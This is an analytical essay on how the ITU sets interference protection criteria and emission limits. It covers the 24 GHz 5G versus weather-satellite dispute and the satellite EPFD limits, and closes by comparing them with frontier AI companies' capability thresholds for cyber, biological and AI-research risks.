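All the limits are per 200 MHz. The −20 dBW in the second row is the leakage the simulation assumes for each base station. If every base station leaks 25.2 dB less, the total falls by 25.2 dB and just meets the criterion, so the limit is −45.2 dBW. The starting figure doesn't affect the limit. Had the study started from −30 dBW, the excess would have been 15.2 dB and the limit would have been the same.

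The first 3 dB deduction accounts for leakage from phones. If base stations and phones each used the full allowance, the total would be twice the permitted level. The second deduction accounts for other services that interfere with the same sensors. Together, the deductions leave base stations a quarter of the allowance. The final limit of −51.2 dBW is less than eight millionths of a watt.

The study finds that interference would exceed −166 dBW about 71% of the time if base stations and phones kept leaking at the assumed levels. This figure and the limits above depend on the antenna model, which became the most contested assumption in the 24 GHz dispute.

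### Physics and judgement

Some of the calculation is physics. Boltzmann's constant is the same in every country, and so is the way a signal weakens as it spreads out. Delegations can measure how much of the signal the atmosphere absorbs. The model for buildings and other obstacles is less certain because it describes typical surroundings statistically, but delegations can test it against measurements. If two delegations disagree on these points, they have a way to find out who is right.

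The criterion contains several choices. Forecasters decide that they need 0.05 kelvin, and physics determines the corresponding power. The 20% is also a choice. If RS.2017 allowed 50%, the criterion and the resulting emission limit would both be about 4 dB looser. The 0.01% follows from a requirement that 99.99% of the data be usable. RS.2017 accepts 99.9% for a nearby band, 22.21 to 22.5 GHz, so interference may exceed the level there ten times as often.

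Even the size of the area affects the percentage. Most base stations are in cities, so a larger area would normally include more empty land and make the percentage look better. ITU-R lets a study use a different area if it can justify the change.

The expected network is a forecast. Doubling the number of active base stations, for example by assuming a 40% load instead of 20%, adds about 3 dB to the total interference and lowers the limit by the same amount, as much as either deduction in the table. The location of the base stations can matter just as much. WMO describes a calculation for 170 square km of the Paris region, the area one sensor covers in a single reading. Under the agreed inputs, this area had 406 base stations. Moving some of France's expected base stations to more populated areas raised the number to 1,443 and the interference by 5.5 dB, without changing the national total.

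Nobody can check such a forecast until companies build the network. NASA and NOAA had doubts about another input, the position of phones. The agreed inputs cluster phones near the centre of the direction a base station faces, and the agencies could find no physical reason for this. An even spread seemed more appropriate to them, but they kept the agreed version to follow the group's guidance.

The equal split between base stations and phones is simple, but not obviously right. In the simulation, base stations cause about five times as much interference as phones, and other studies assumed that they would account for 80% or 90% of the total. With a 90/10 split, the base station limit before the final deduction would loosen from −48.2 to −45.7 dBW, while the phone limit would tighten from −41.0 to −48.0 dBW. The sensors would get the same protection either way. Measuring interference can't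 settle which split to use, because the choice is about whether the makers of base stations or of phones should have to do more to reduce emissions.

Similarly, the last 3 dB is based on giving mobile networks half the allowance and all other services together the other half. Working Party 7C proposed this figure. WMO lists at least three other kinds of service that already interfere with the sensors. If mobile networks and three others had equal shares, the deduction would be 6 dB and the limit −54.2 dBW. Several of the studies submitted to Task Group 5/1 made no deduction, and WMO criticised them for making the effect of 5G look smaller than it was. The criticism is fair because the criterion covers all sources together, but that doesn't show that 3 dB is the right amount.

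The calculation also does not determine what regulators should do with the result, which ITU-R treats as a regulatory matter outside the scope of its method. In July 2018, European regulators chose a limit of −42 dBW for base stations, though a WMO study had concluded that full protection required −54 dBW. WMO called the European figure a "balanced sharing of burden" and said it could not accept a looser limit.

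## How are contested assumptions resolved? The 24 GHz dispute

When European regulators chose −42 dBW in July 2018, the ITU as a whole had not yet agreed on a limit for base stations near 24 GHz. The 2015 WRC had asked for the studies, and the 2019 WRC had to decide how much power 5G networks at 24.25 to 27.5 GHz could leak into the weather satellites' band. Shortly before the 2019 conference, three engineers at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany collected the competing proposals in *26 GHz mmWave Unwanted Emissions Study* (Wansch, Hofmann and Heyn, 2019). The proposed limits for base stations ranged from −20 to −55 dBW per 200 MHz (the limits below use the same bandwidth). The loosest would allow about 3,000 times as much leakage as the strictest.

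Neither side could easily switch to other frequencies. The satellites measure water vapour, which emits microwaves at particular frequencies, so they can't take the same measurement in another band. The mobile industry wanted wide blocks of spectrum, at least 1 GHz for each network according to the equipment makers' association GSA (2018). This range was one of the industry's two top priorities.

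### What the studies found

Task Group 5/1 met five times between May 2017 and August 2018. Some of its inputs arrived only in November 2017, which left nine months for the final calculations. The group agreed on baseline assumptions and allowed sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation with an input changed.

NASA and NOAA counted twelve studies. The group's final summary, which WMO reprinted, covers ten, one of them still unfinished. Contributors included France, Brazil, the European space and weather satellite agencies, and the equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia. The main results for base stations depend on whether the study assumes that leaked power spreads out or forms a beam, and whether it makes the 3 dB deduction for other services.

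| Assumptions | Studies with results | Limit needed (dBW) |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage spreads out, 3 dB deduction (the baseline) | 5 | −42 to −49 |
| Leakage spreads out, no deduction | 3 | −39 to −40 |
| Baseline, but with more base stations in populated areas | 2 | −54 to −55 |
| Leakage forms a beam, 3 dB deduction | 5 | −35 to −42 |
| Leakage forms a beam, no deduction | 4 | −32 to −37.5 |

The first row is the best evidence in the dispute for the ITU's method. Ericsson and Nokia had reason to want a loose limit, but with the baseline assumptions Ericsson got −42 to −49 dBW and Nokia got −42 to −47. The satellite agencies got −48. Part of the remaining spread came from technical choices, such as whether to use the middle or the extreme of the distribution of results.

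The two sides even agreed on why the other results differed. WMO named three contested assumptions: the antenna pattern, the number of base stations in a satellite's view, and the deduction for other services. GSA's list of six items included all three.

### Does leaked power form a beam?

A 5G base station in these studies has an antenna with an eight-by-eight grid of small elements. It adjusts the signal going to each element so that the waves reinforce one another in a narrow beam towards a phone, a technique called beamforming. But the leaked power comes largely from imperfections in the electronics, and the waves leaking from different elements may not be synchronised. If they aren't, the leakage spreads out as it would from a single element, and more of it travels up towards satellites.

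The baseline assumed that leakage spreads out, following an ITU-R recommendation that the mobile specialists in Working Party 5D themselves used as a reference. During the Task Group's discussions, the mobile industry argued that this assumption might be out of date and that leakage could still form a beam.

NASA and NOAA ran their simulation with both antenna patterns. With the single-element pattern, leakage from each base station had to stay below −45.2 dBW (before the deductions for phones and other services). With the full array, the limit was −35.8 dBW. Changing this one assumption therefore allowed each base station to leak nearly nine times as much power.

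But the same change tightened the limit for phones, from −38.0 to −44.1 dBW. The combined interference from phones and base stations falls by only about 1 dB, though this is a rough sum because the two may not peak at the same time. Brazil's study, which reported phones and base stations together, found a similar change of 1 to 2 dB. Ericsson's study, however, found looser limits for both when leakage formed a beam. The public argument over beamforming was mostly about base stations, which made the assumption look more decisive than some of the studies suggest.

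Measurements could have settled much of this. WMO says that governments repeatedly asked the industry for them and got none, although GSA wrote in December 2018 that equipment for parts of these frequency ranges had been available that year. Without measurements, the Task Group's members agreed that leakage might keep its beam shape "to some extent", but that the available model could underestimate the power going in other directions.

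WMO also tested what would happen if a few phones were higher than the base station, for example on the upper floors of a building, so that some beams pointed upwards. With only 1% to 3% of phones in such positions, interference could be worse than in the baseline. WMO said it would accept a beamforming assumption if the industry supplied evidence and a suitable antenna model.

### Could manufacturers meet a strict limit?

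GSA called the European limit of −42 dBW "not workable". It said that even −37 dBW would substantially reduce performance, raise costs and force outdoor base stations to stay 1 to 1.5 GHz away from the satellites' band.

Wansch and colleagues took each proposed limit as given and examined what equipment would meet it, whereas the Task Group's studies calculated how much interference would reach a satellite. They found that manufacturers could often meet the limits through careful amplifier design, and could otherwise add miniature filters costing $1 to $2 each. Fitting a filter to each element of a 64-element antenna would cost $64 to $128.

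With one type of filter, medium-range and local base stations could meet −42 dBW and still use the whole range from 24.25 GHz. Wide-area base stations would lose about 200 MHz with the version the engineers examined, but they expected a small redesign could remove this loss. With a second type of filter, the loss would be 500 MHz at −42 dBW and 1 GHz at −55 dBW.

These findings make "not workable" look exaggerated, but they don't prove a strict limit would have been easy to meet. Manufacturers weren't yet mass-producing the better filter, and every filter also weakens the wanted signal a little.

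GSA's proposal shows how a series of small choices can produce a convenient number. GSA started from −34.5 dBW, the result of Ericsson's study with beamforming and no deduction for other services. It tightened this by 6 dB, with 2 dB each for a correction to the antenna model, for other services and for the presence of several mobile operators. It then loosened the limit by 7 dB, to a final −33.5 dBW.

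Six of those 7 dB were for safety margins. Manufacturers normally build equipment to leak less than the limit, so that ageing, heat and variations in production don't push it over. GSA was right that real leakage is therefore lower than the studies assumed. But if regulators loosen the limit by 6 dB for this reason, they depend on manufacturers keeping a margin that the rules don't require.

### Why the United States had no agreed study

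In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates commercial use of radio frequencies, NTIA manages the federal government's own use, and the State Department leads the delegation to each WRC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated why the FCC could not agree with NTIA, NOAA or NASA. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) shows that the dispute began among US agencies.

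The FCC opened the 24 GHz band to mobile networks in November 2017, while the Task Group was still working. It applied its usual leakage limit, equivalent to −20 dBW, which came from rules written for other uses. NASA suggested that the FCC promise to change the limit if the international studies showed a need. NOAA didn't comment until June 2018. The FCC later cited the lack of earlier objections as a reason to support similar limits internationally.

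In March 2019 the FCC began auctioning licences for the band over the objections of NOAA and NASA. The auction drew nearly $2 billion in bids, according to Physics Today's *NOAA warns of threat to weather forecasts from 5G spectrum*. Once the auction had begun, a stricter limit would have reduced the value of the licences the government was selling.

Meanwhile, NOAA had prepared a study for each of the Task Group's five meetings, and the US process called for the agencies to agree on each study before it was submitted internationally. The first, in May 2017, was mostly an outline. The next two used the international inputs as they became available. Before the fourth meeting, in May 2018, the FCC objected to some of NOAA's methods. The agencies compromised by reporting results from both agencies' methods, with NOAA's in square brackets to mark them as provisional. NOAA accepted this on the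 understanding that the agencies would keep evaluating the methods before the next meeting.

They couldn't agree on the fifth study, for August 2018, so the United States submitted no final study on weather satellites to the Task Group's last meeting and entered the later negotiations without one.

The agencies kept trying for another nine months. In November 2018, the FCC and industry representatives asked to see intermediate steps in NOAA's calculation, but NOAA's commercial software couldn't produce them. NASA and NOAA repeated the work with NASA's own software and arrived at the −45.2 dBW figure. The FCC saw the new study in March 2019 and objected again, this time to the assumptions about 5G deployment and the satellite sensor, among other things. Meetings continued until May without a result.

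The argument then became public. In May, NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, told Congress that the FCC's limit would cut NOAA's water vapour data by 77% (AIP's FYI, *New Global 5G Standard Worries Meteorologists*, 2019). In June, the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, told the Senate that the study behind NOAA's position was fundamentally flawed because 5G was a "rifle shot" and not a "shotgun blast" (Next TV, *FCC Pai*). In a letter to a member of Congress, FCC commissioner O'Rielly (2019) added that the study relied on worst cases, ignored beamforming and realistic hotspots, left out the 250 MHz gap between the two bands, and assumed that base stations and phones transmit at the same time.

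NOAA and NASA replied that their inputs came from the international expert groups, in which the FCC had taken part. Their written study answers several of the objections:

- **Beamforming:** The study includes a beamforming case. Even then, interference from leakage of −20 dBW would exceed the permitted level 24% of the time, far more than the 0.01% that the criterion allows.
- **Hotspots:** The study uses the Task Group's own hotspot densities.
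- **Simultaneous transmission:** Phones and base stations do transmit at the same moment, but a base station never transmits while its own phones do.
- **The 250 MHz gap:** A gap makes it easier for equipment to leak less. It doesn't change how much leakage the satellites can tolerate, which is what the study was trying to find out.

The objection about worst cases is stronger, because the study assumes that every active base station leaks the maximum the rules allow. That assumption is reasonable for testing a limit, but it is a poor way to predict how much interference satellites will receive.

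The FCC did not have a better study of its own, and its −20 dBW limit had never met the standard it applied to NOAA's figure. Next TV's *Pai to Hill* reported that Pai wrote to members of Congress that no "validated study" showed existing limits to be insufficient, and that the Commerce Department's proposed limits would make the band unusable for 5G. Senators had already asked the FCC for the models and assumptions behind its limit, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns 5G Auction Could Damage U.S. Weather Forecasting, Data Collection* (2019).

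The FCC won the argument inside the government. Shortly before an important international meeting, it asked the Executive Office of the President to support its position. Some officials in the other agencies told GAO they didn't know who had made the final decision. The United States then supported limits that matched the FCC's rules, although the studies it had submitted to the Task Group pointed to much stricter ones. FCC officials told GAO that a country can base its position on things other than technical studies, and the ITU's rules allow this.

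### The 2019 compromise

At the conference in Egypt, Europe argued for a strict limit and countries in the Americas for a looser one. Their plans for the band help to explain the split. European 5G networks operate above 25 GHz, whereas US licences start at 24.25 GHz, so a strict limit would restrict European networks less.

After four weeks, the delegates agreed on limits in two stages. Base stations may leak up to −33 dBW (about half a milliwatt), but those that enter service after 1 September 2027 must stay below −39 dBW. For phones and other mobile stations, the limit is −29 dBW, or −35 dBW if they enter service after that date. Equipment already in use by then does not have to meet the stricter limits. Viola reports in *The implications of WRC-19 for 5G* that delegates nicknamed the arrangement "grandfather backwards".

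The delay has a technical rationale. Interference adds up, so a small network can leak more per base station than a large one without exceeding the same total. The two limits differ by 6 dB, a factor of four, which would be offset if a network had a quarter as many active base stations as the studies expected. But the limit changes on a set date, regardless of how many base stations companies have built.

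WMO objected that the rules could lead to nearly ten times as much interfering leakage as it had recommended. SpaceNews also reports that WMO had asked for −55 dBW before the conference. These statements are inconsistent, because the outcome, −33 dBW, is about 160 times as much as −55 dBW. WMO was probably comparing the outcome with −42 dBW, the European limit it had reluctantly accepted, because −33 dBW is about eight times that level.

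WMO also warned that companies might build 5G networks faster than the negotiators expected. Renee Leduc, a weather policy consultant, told SpaceNews that the exemption for older equipment gave companies a reason to hurry.

The United States took five more years to put the limits into its own rules. In June 2021, NTIA urged the FCC to do so. The FCC adopted the limits in late November 2024 and published them in December. By then every commenter, including mobile operators, supported limits at least this strict, and NOAA described them as a compromise. The FCC's *Modifying Emissions Limits* (2024) explains that the agency rejected stricter limits because nobody had submitted specific technical data to justify them.

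The FCC also pointed to nearly 40,000 fixed radio links that operate just below the satellites' band under the −20 dBW limit, without any sign of harmful interference. This is weak evidence, because the interference that worries forecasters looks like real weather and could go unreported. The argument continues over other satellite bands. AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists, has warned the FCC about 5G next to those near 37 and 50 GHz.

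### Four ways of handling disagreement

Agreed inputs let anyone see how far a study had departed from the baseline and what difference this made, but they were less effective at holding agencies to what had been agreed. The FCC disputed inputs from groups it had belonged to, and the US process had no procedure for deciding whether an objection was good enough to reopen an agreed input. NOAA and NASA suggested to GAO that objectors should have to give technical details and propose an alternative value. GAO recommended that the FCC and NTIA write procedures for choosing assumptions and methods, and both agencies broadly agreed to act.

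Sensitivity analyses showed how much each disputed assumption affected the result. The deduction for other services changed it by 3 dB, and moving base stations into populated areas changed it by 6 to 9 dB. This helps negotiators see which disagreements matter most, but it also gave every delegation a credible number to cite. GSA wrote that most studies supported a limit of −32 to −37 dBW. In the Task Group's summary, limits in that range came mainly from calculations with beamforming, many of which made no deduction for other services.

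**Parallel results** suited the Task Group better than the US government. The Task Group could give the conference several answers because the conference's job was to choose among them. The US agencies needed a single position, so printing both sets of results only postponed their disagreement from May to August 2018. They had not set a test for deciding which method was right.

Phased limits ended the dispute without either side conceding that its assumptions were wrong, and the delegates never decided whether leakage forms a beam. Europe got close to the limit it wanted, and the Americas avoided it for almost eight years.

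The studies narrowed the bargaining mainly by ruling out lenient limits. None of the base station limits in the Task Group's summary came within 10 dB of the −20 dBW that the United States supported. The studies ruled out very few strict limits, since plausible assumptions about where companies would build led to a limit of −55 dBW. Diplomats still had to settle on a limit within a range of about 25 dB, or a factor of 300.

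The first limit, −33 dBW, is close to −31 dBW, the midpoint between the US and European positions, and closer still to GSA's −33.5 dBW. A delegate could defend it on technical grounds only by siding with the industry on most of the contested assumptions. The second limit, −39 dBW, has more technical support, since it lies within the range for beamforming with a deduction for other services and almost meets the baseline results without that deduction. An ITU spokesperson told AIP's FYI that the conference had considered both "results from studies and values proposed" by its participants. The proposed values probably influenced the first limit more than the second.

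## What happens when an agreed limit outlasts its assumptions?

The limits that states agreed in 2019 for base stations near 24 GHz will tighten automatically in 2027. The limits they set in 2000 to protect geostationary satellites from satellites in lower orbits have no date for revision, and in 2023 they couldn't agree on whether to reopen them.

### What the limits measure

A geostationary satellite circles above the equator once a day, so it appears still from the ground and a dish can point at it permanently. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky and can pass through the dish's line of sight. The two kinds share many frequencies between 10.7 and 30 GHz, and the Radio Regulations forbid the lower satellites to cause unacceptable interference to the geostationary ones.

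The limits apply to a quantity called equivalent power flux density, or EPFD. It is the total power that a constellation of moving satellites delivers to a receiver, adjusted for the direction it comes from. For a dish on the ground:

EPFD = 10 log₁₀ Σ (Pᵢ × Gᵢ / Gₘₐₓ)

Here Pᵢ is the power per square metre arriving from satellite i within a set bandwidth, Gᵢ is the dish's gain in that satellite's direction, and Gₘₐₓ is the dish's gain in the direction it points. A satellite in the dish's line of sight counts in full, while one off to the side, where the dish is a thousand times less sensitive, counts for a thousandth.

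Like the protection criteria for other services, the limits combine levels with percentages of time. They vary with frequency and dish size, and separate limits apply to one constellation and to all constellations together.

### The assumptions of the 1990s

The 1997 WRC adopted provisional limits, and the 2000 conference settled them after joint studies at the ITU. In a proposal the ITU published for the 2023 conference, supporters of a review describe how experts derived the limits. The experts started from a criterion for brief interference, which allowed all constellations together to increase the time a link is out of service by up to 10%. They divided this allowance among an assumed 3.5 constellations and set no criterion for long-term interference.

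A link that is out of service 0.1% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Ten percent of that is about 53 minutes, and splitting it equally gives each constellation 15 minutes.

The figure of 3.5 was a reasonable guess, since SpaceX, Amazon, Eutelsat and SES all now have constellations. The assumptions about technology have held up less well. According to the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the order that changed the US rules, the experts worked from theoretical designs for constellations that companies were then proposing. Modern satellites can steer narrow beams away from a dish that needs protection. Many geostationary links now use adaptive coding and modulation, which slows the link when the signal weakens instead of letting it fail. The operator Telesat told the FCC that nearly all geostationary networks at about 17 to 20 GHz use the technique,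 but that only 50 to 60% of those near 12 GHz do, and that no television broadcasters near 12 GHz use it.

The ITU's software for checking compliance contains further assumptions. Amazon estimates that the software's model of a receiving dish exaggerates interference from the side by 7.7 dB, a factor of about six. The software also assumes that a constellation always serves a customer with the satellite in the worst position for interference. Amazon says this overstates the interference, while Viasat, which operates geostationary satellites, says it might understate it.

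Even some companies that benefit from the limits find parts of them hard to defend. The limits for 19.7 to 20.2 GHz are much stricter than those for 17.3 to 18.6 GHz. SES, which operates satellites in both geostationary and lower orbits, agrees with Amazon that the stricter limits are overprotective. Viasat defends them, arguing that the experts expected many small dishes in that band.

To comply with the limits, a constellation can transmit at lower power, keep its beams away from the line of geostationary satellites, or serve each area with fewer satellites at a time. SpaceX's Starlink initially had to serve each area with only one satellite at a time on any given frequency. Adding satellites can only partly make up for these restrictions, and it costs money.

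### Reopening the study

The ITU has already used a newer approach in other frequency bands. In 2019 a WRC adopted rules for how the two kinds of satellite share frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, using criteria based on how much data a geostationary link loses instead of EPFD limits. Eutelsat calls those bands "greenfield" because operators had built little there. States were able to agree on a new method where few companies had investments to protect.

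For the older bands, ten countries in the Americas, including the United States, asked the 2023 conference in Dubai (WRC-23) to put a review of the EPFD limits on the agenda for 2027. Transfinite, a radio consultancy, calls this the "hottest topic at WRC-23". Delegates refused on 12 December, as de Selding reported in *WRC-23 gives GEO fleet operators near-term victory*.

The compromise appears only in the conference's minutes. It invites ITU-R to study the limits "in order to ensure the continued protection" of geostationary networks, and to report the results to the 2027 conference "without any regulatory consequences". Under the compromise, members should not submit the work under agenda item 9.1. The consultant Katherine Gizinski said in Communications Daily's *Satellite EPFD Fight Expected Before FCC and During WRC-27 Prep* (2024) that this item is often a "back door" onto the following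 conference's agenda.

Both camps claimed that the wording supported them. Viasat told SpaceNews that the conference had firmly rejected a change and that nobody should get around this "through procedural means". On that reading, states could not debate new limits until 2031 at the earliest. SpaceX wrote to the FCC that the studies should lead to new rules as soon as 2027, with "no consequences for GSO [geostationary] satellite operators". An alliance that Amazon created also saw "paths" to a revision in 2027 but didn't say what they were.

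Gizinski explained that, under the second reading, states could revise the limits if geostationary satellites kept at least the same protection. A lawyer who had attended the conference told Communications Daily that the treaty usually uses the term "regulatory measures", so the meaning of "consequences" was open to argument. The lawyer added that each conference is sovereign and can't bind the next.

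Viasat's reading fits the wording of the 2023 minutes better, especially alongside the ban on using item 9.1. But the argument from sovereignty doesn't depend on that wording. If enough governments want to change the limits in 2027, they will probably do so despite the minutes.

The dispute then continued in the studies. Working Party 4A, the ITU's group for satellite efficiency and interference, received nine contributions on the limits for its May 2025 meeting. Members agreed to only four sessions and spent three of them introducing the papers. According to the chair's report, which the FCC quotes, they ran out of time to discuss the combined document and couldn't agree on its title. The FCC blames delaying tactics, while the chair's report mentions only a lack of time, though the members had set the number of sessions themselves.

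By November, the title of ITU's *Technical studies in response to WRC-23 minutes on Article 22 epfd limits* (2025) still included the bracketed text "[without any regulatory consequences [for information]]". In April 2026 the United States submitted ITU's *Proposed updates to technical studies in response to WRC-23 minutes* (2026). France analysed a set of satellite links in ITU's *Technical studies on epfd limits in RR Article 22* (2026). So a year before the CPM's second session, members were still revising the studies. Even if they finish in time, no group has the job of turning the results into methods, because the topic has no agenda item of its own.

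At 24 GHz, states disagreed about the studies' inputs but accepted that the results would inform a decision. In the EPFD dispute, the parties disagree about what the studies are for. This gives anyone content with the existing limits a reason to slow the studies, because the limits stay in place while the studies are unfinished.

### The United States moves first

The United States didn't wait. On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted new rules for signals from satellites to the ground at 10.7–12.7, 17.3–18.6 and 19.7–20.2 GHz. A constellation serving the United States can still comply with the EPFD limits. Alternatively, it can reach agreements with the geostationary operators or, where it has no agreement, show that it meets these criteria:

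| Criterion | Links it protects | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% loss of average throughput | Those with adaptive coding | A link averaging 100 megabits per second falls to 97 |
| 0.1% added unavailability | All | Up to about 8.8 more hours out of service per year |
| Interference-to-noise ratio of −10.5 dB for 80% of the time | Those without adaptive coding | Interference of about 9% of the noise, with more allowed in the other 20% of the time |

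Constellations must also keep their beams at least 3 degrees away from any geostationary satellite that serves the United States on the same frequency.

The 0.1% is an absolute increase. The FCC rejected a relative measure because it would be extremely strict for the most reliable links. If availability falls from 99.99% to 99.98%, the absolute change is only 0.01 percentage points, but time out of service doubles. But for a link that is already out of service 0.1% of the time, the new criterion allows each constellation to add 8.8 hours of outage a year, about 35 times the 15 minutes implied by the old derivation. The FCC expects the actual effect to be far smaller, because the other criteria will usually restrict a constellation first and the most reliable links use larger dishes that pick up less interference.

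The FCC also declined to limit the total from all constellations, so there is no overall allowance to divide among them. It argued that nobody had proposed a workable total and that the ITU still hadn't settled how to apply its own after more than 25 years. The lack of an overall limit could cause trouble if several large constellations each use their full allowance.

The decision doesn't break the treaty, because the Radio Regulations let a constellation exceed the limits "on the territory of any country whose administration has so agreed". The FCC still requires constellations registered by the United States to meet the limits in neighbouring countries that haven't agreed, and says narrow beams make this possible.

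The rules took effect on 13 July 2026, except for the two provisions that create the alternative route. The Federal Register notice in May delayed those indefinitely, and their paperwork requirements may need review. SpaceX and Amazon had already received waivers earlier in the year. SpaceX's, granted in January, covers eight satellites serving the same area at once. When the 2027 conference opens in Shanghai in October, SpaceX will have had permission to exceed the limits in the United States for 21 months. Delegates will be able to ask what happened to geostationary services, but it will also be harder for the United States to return to the old limits.

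The United States wants other countries to follow. The head of NTIA supported changes to their power limits (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA to Release 7 GHz Study at Dec. 10 Event in Washington*). Later in November, NTIA said the US delegation would push to extend the FCC's approach internationally (Neenan, 2026, *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC*). In *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, Kane and Scherer (2026), who also favour a revision, explain that domestic reform isn't enough for US companies because many countries copy the ITU's rules directly into their own.

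### What the evidence supports

Unlike the 24 GHz negotiators, who never got the measurements they wanted, the FCC had some. SpaceX tested Starlink's effect on ordinary geostationary receivers in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana. In one test, with eight satellites serving the area and beams kept 4 degrees from the geostationary ones, the average loss of signal quality was less than 0.1 dB, which reduces throughput by less than about 0.7%. In Colombia, unavailability rose by about 0.05%, half of what the new criterion allows. Amazon submitted simulations of its own constellation, in which the worst-affected of ten links lost 2.72% of its throughput with eight satellites per area and a separation of 2 degrees.

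Interested parties ran these tests on their own systems. Opponents pointed out that SpaceX tested only frequencies near 12 GHz, didn't cover a full year of rain, and placed receivers at the centre of the geostationary beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. DIRECTV, the US satellite television company, asked for independent tests. The FCC refused, saying they would take too long. It also noted, fairly, that SES and Eutelsat could have run tests with their own satellites in lower orbits, but SpaceX's tests were still not independent.

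In DIRECTV's simulations, the configuration SpaceX had tested would add more than 0.1% unavailability in Lima. The FCC replied that its rules won't permit a configuration that fails the criteria. That reply answers the objection about Lima, but not objections to the criteria themselves. Eutelsat, for example, calculated that a customer could lose 13.62% of throughput for about 15 minutes a day while the average loss stayed within 3%. The FCC considered this an unlikely combination of worst cases.

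The tests show that Starlink can exceed the old limits with little effect on the receivers tested, but not that 3% is the right loss to allow. The FCC chose that figure partly because the ITU had used it in the higher bands and nobody had proposed another. Similarly, 328 of the example links that constellations must protect came from a list filed by SpaceX, because the geostationary operators who criticised the list hadn't offered one. Expecting objectors to propose alternatives, as NOAA and NASA had wanted at 24 GHz, helps a study progress but favours whoever has the resources to do the work first.

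Some comparisons in the dispute were also misleading. Amazon said the limits near 12 GHz were 3.5 to 12 times stricter than Recommendation S.1432, which lets other satellite systems add 25% to the noise. Viasat correctly replied that the 25% is a total for all other satellite systems, including geostationary ones, not an allowance for one constellation.

### The value of a limit that stays put

The geostationary operators' better argument is about the money they have already spent on satellites that can't move out of the way. SES told the FCC that companies had designed and launched satellites near 12 GHz expecting the limits to remain. Jennifer Manner of EchoStar made a similar point in Via Satellite's *Satellite Issues Take Center-Stage at WRC-23*, saying that countries and companies have spent "a huge amount of money" on geostationary fleets, so gradual change would be better.

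Stable limits helped the newcomers too. An operator whose constellation met them had fulfilled its duty to every geostationary network, without negotiating with each owner. SpaceX had launched more than 5,000 Starlink satellites under these rules by the end of 2023. According to SpaceNews, Viasat and SES credit the stable rules with allowing space businesses to multiply. The FCC replies that for most of the limits' history there were few or no constellations for them to restrict. Both points are reasonable. Starlink's growth shows that the limits didn't prevent investment, but it doesn't show how much more service the same satellites could have provided under looser limits.

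But the investment also gave some companies a reason to defend the limits, whether or not their technical basis still holds. SES wanted to keep the limits near 12 GHz because of existing satellites, yet supported a review of the limits at higher frequencies, where it also had satellites. Viasat accepted a 3% loss when the FCC was deciding how constellations should protect one another, but later opposed the same figure for geostationary networks. Developers would probably defend an AI threshold in the same way once they had built products and safeguards around it, and its assumptions could go out of date much sooner.

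The FCC tried to make some of its assumptions easier to change. It told its Space Bureau to open a review of the example links within 15 days of releasing the order, and to decide within 60 days after comments close. The bureau can add or remove links later without reopening the 3% and 0.1% criteria. But the FCC rejected Amazon's proposal to end the criteria after ten years, and set no date for reviewing them. It also refused requests to phase in the new rules over up to 18 years, because a delay would hold back the constellations.

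## What would a protection criterion for frontier AI look like?

The AI equivalent of a protection criterion would be a tolerable amount of harm, from which states could work backwards to what each developer may release. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, where they try to turn three companies' thresholds into common minimum thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

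| Radio | Frontier AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable interference | Tolerable harm | Loosely |
| Total interference from all transmitters | Added harm from all models together | Loosely |
| Apportionment among services | Each developer's share of the tolerable harm | Only as well as harm adds up |
| Emission limit | Capability threshold plus release condition | Fairly well |

The last row needs both parts because ability alone doesn't determine exposure. A model that only its developer's staff can use puts the public at much less risk than the same model with downloadable weights.

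Tolerable harm only loosely matches a radio protection criterion, partly because a radio criterion also limits how often interference may be high, while expected harm is a single average. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year has the same average as a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 trillion. A rule such as "no more than a 1% chance per year of losses above $10 billion" would be closer to a radio criterion.

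Total risk from AI models is also harder to define than total radio interference. Power from two transmitters adds up, but an attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from a second.

Another difference is that specialists in a radio service write the criterion that protects it, whereas AI companies have so far written the thresholds for their own models.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

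The table paraphrases Anthropic's current wording and the wording that Anterola and colleagues quote from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
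| Chemical and biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the technical work itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
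| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse refer to harm, while OpenAI's describe abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

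Anthropic's policy used to describe a dangerous level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold was unclear. The company dropped the category in February 2026, and version 3.4 doesn't restore it. This mattered in April, when OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards for its release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. By August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model, Astra.

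The companies also measure added danger from different starting points. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its upper weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. The same model could add a lot of danger by one measure and less by another. ITU members had a similar problem when they disagreed about what the percentages in Recommendation S.1432 were percentages of.

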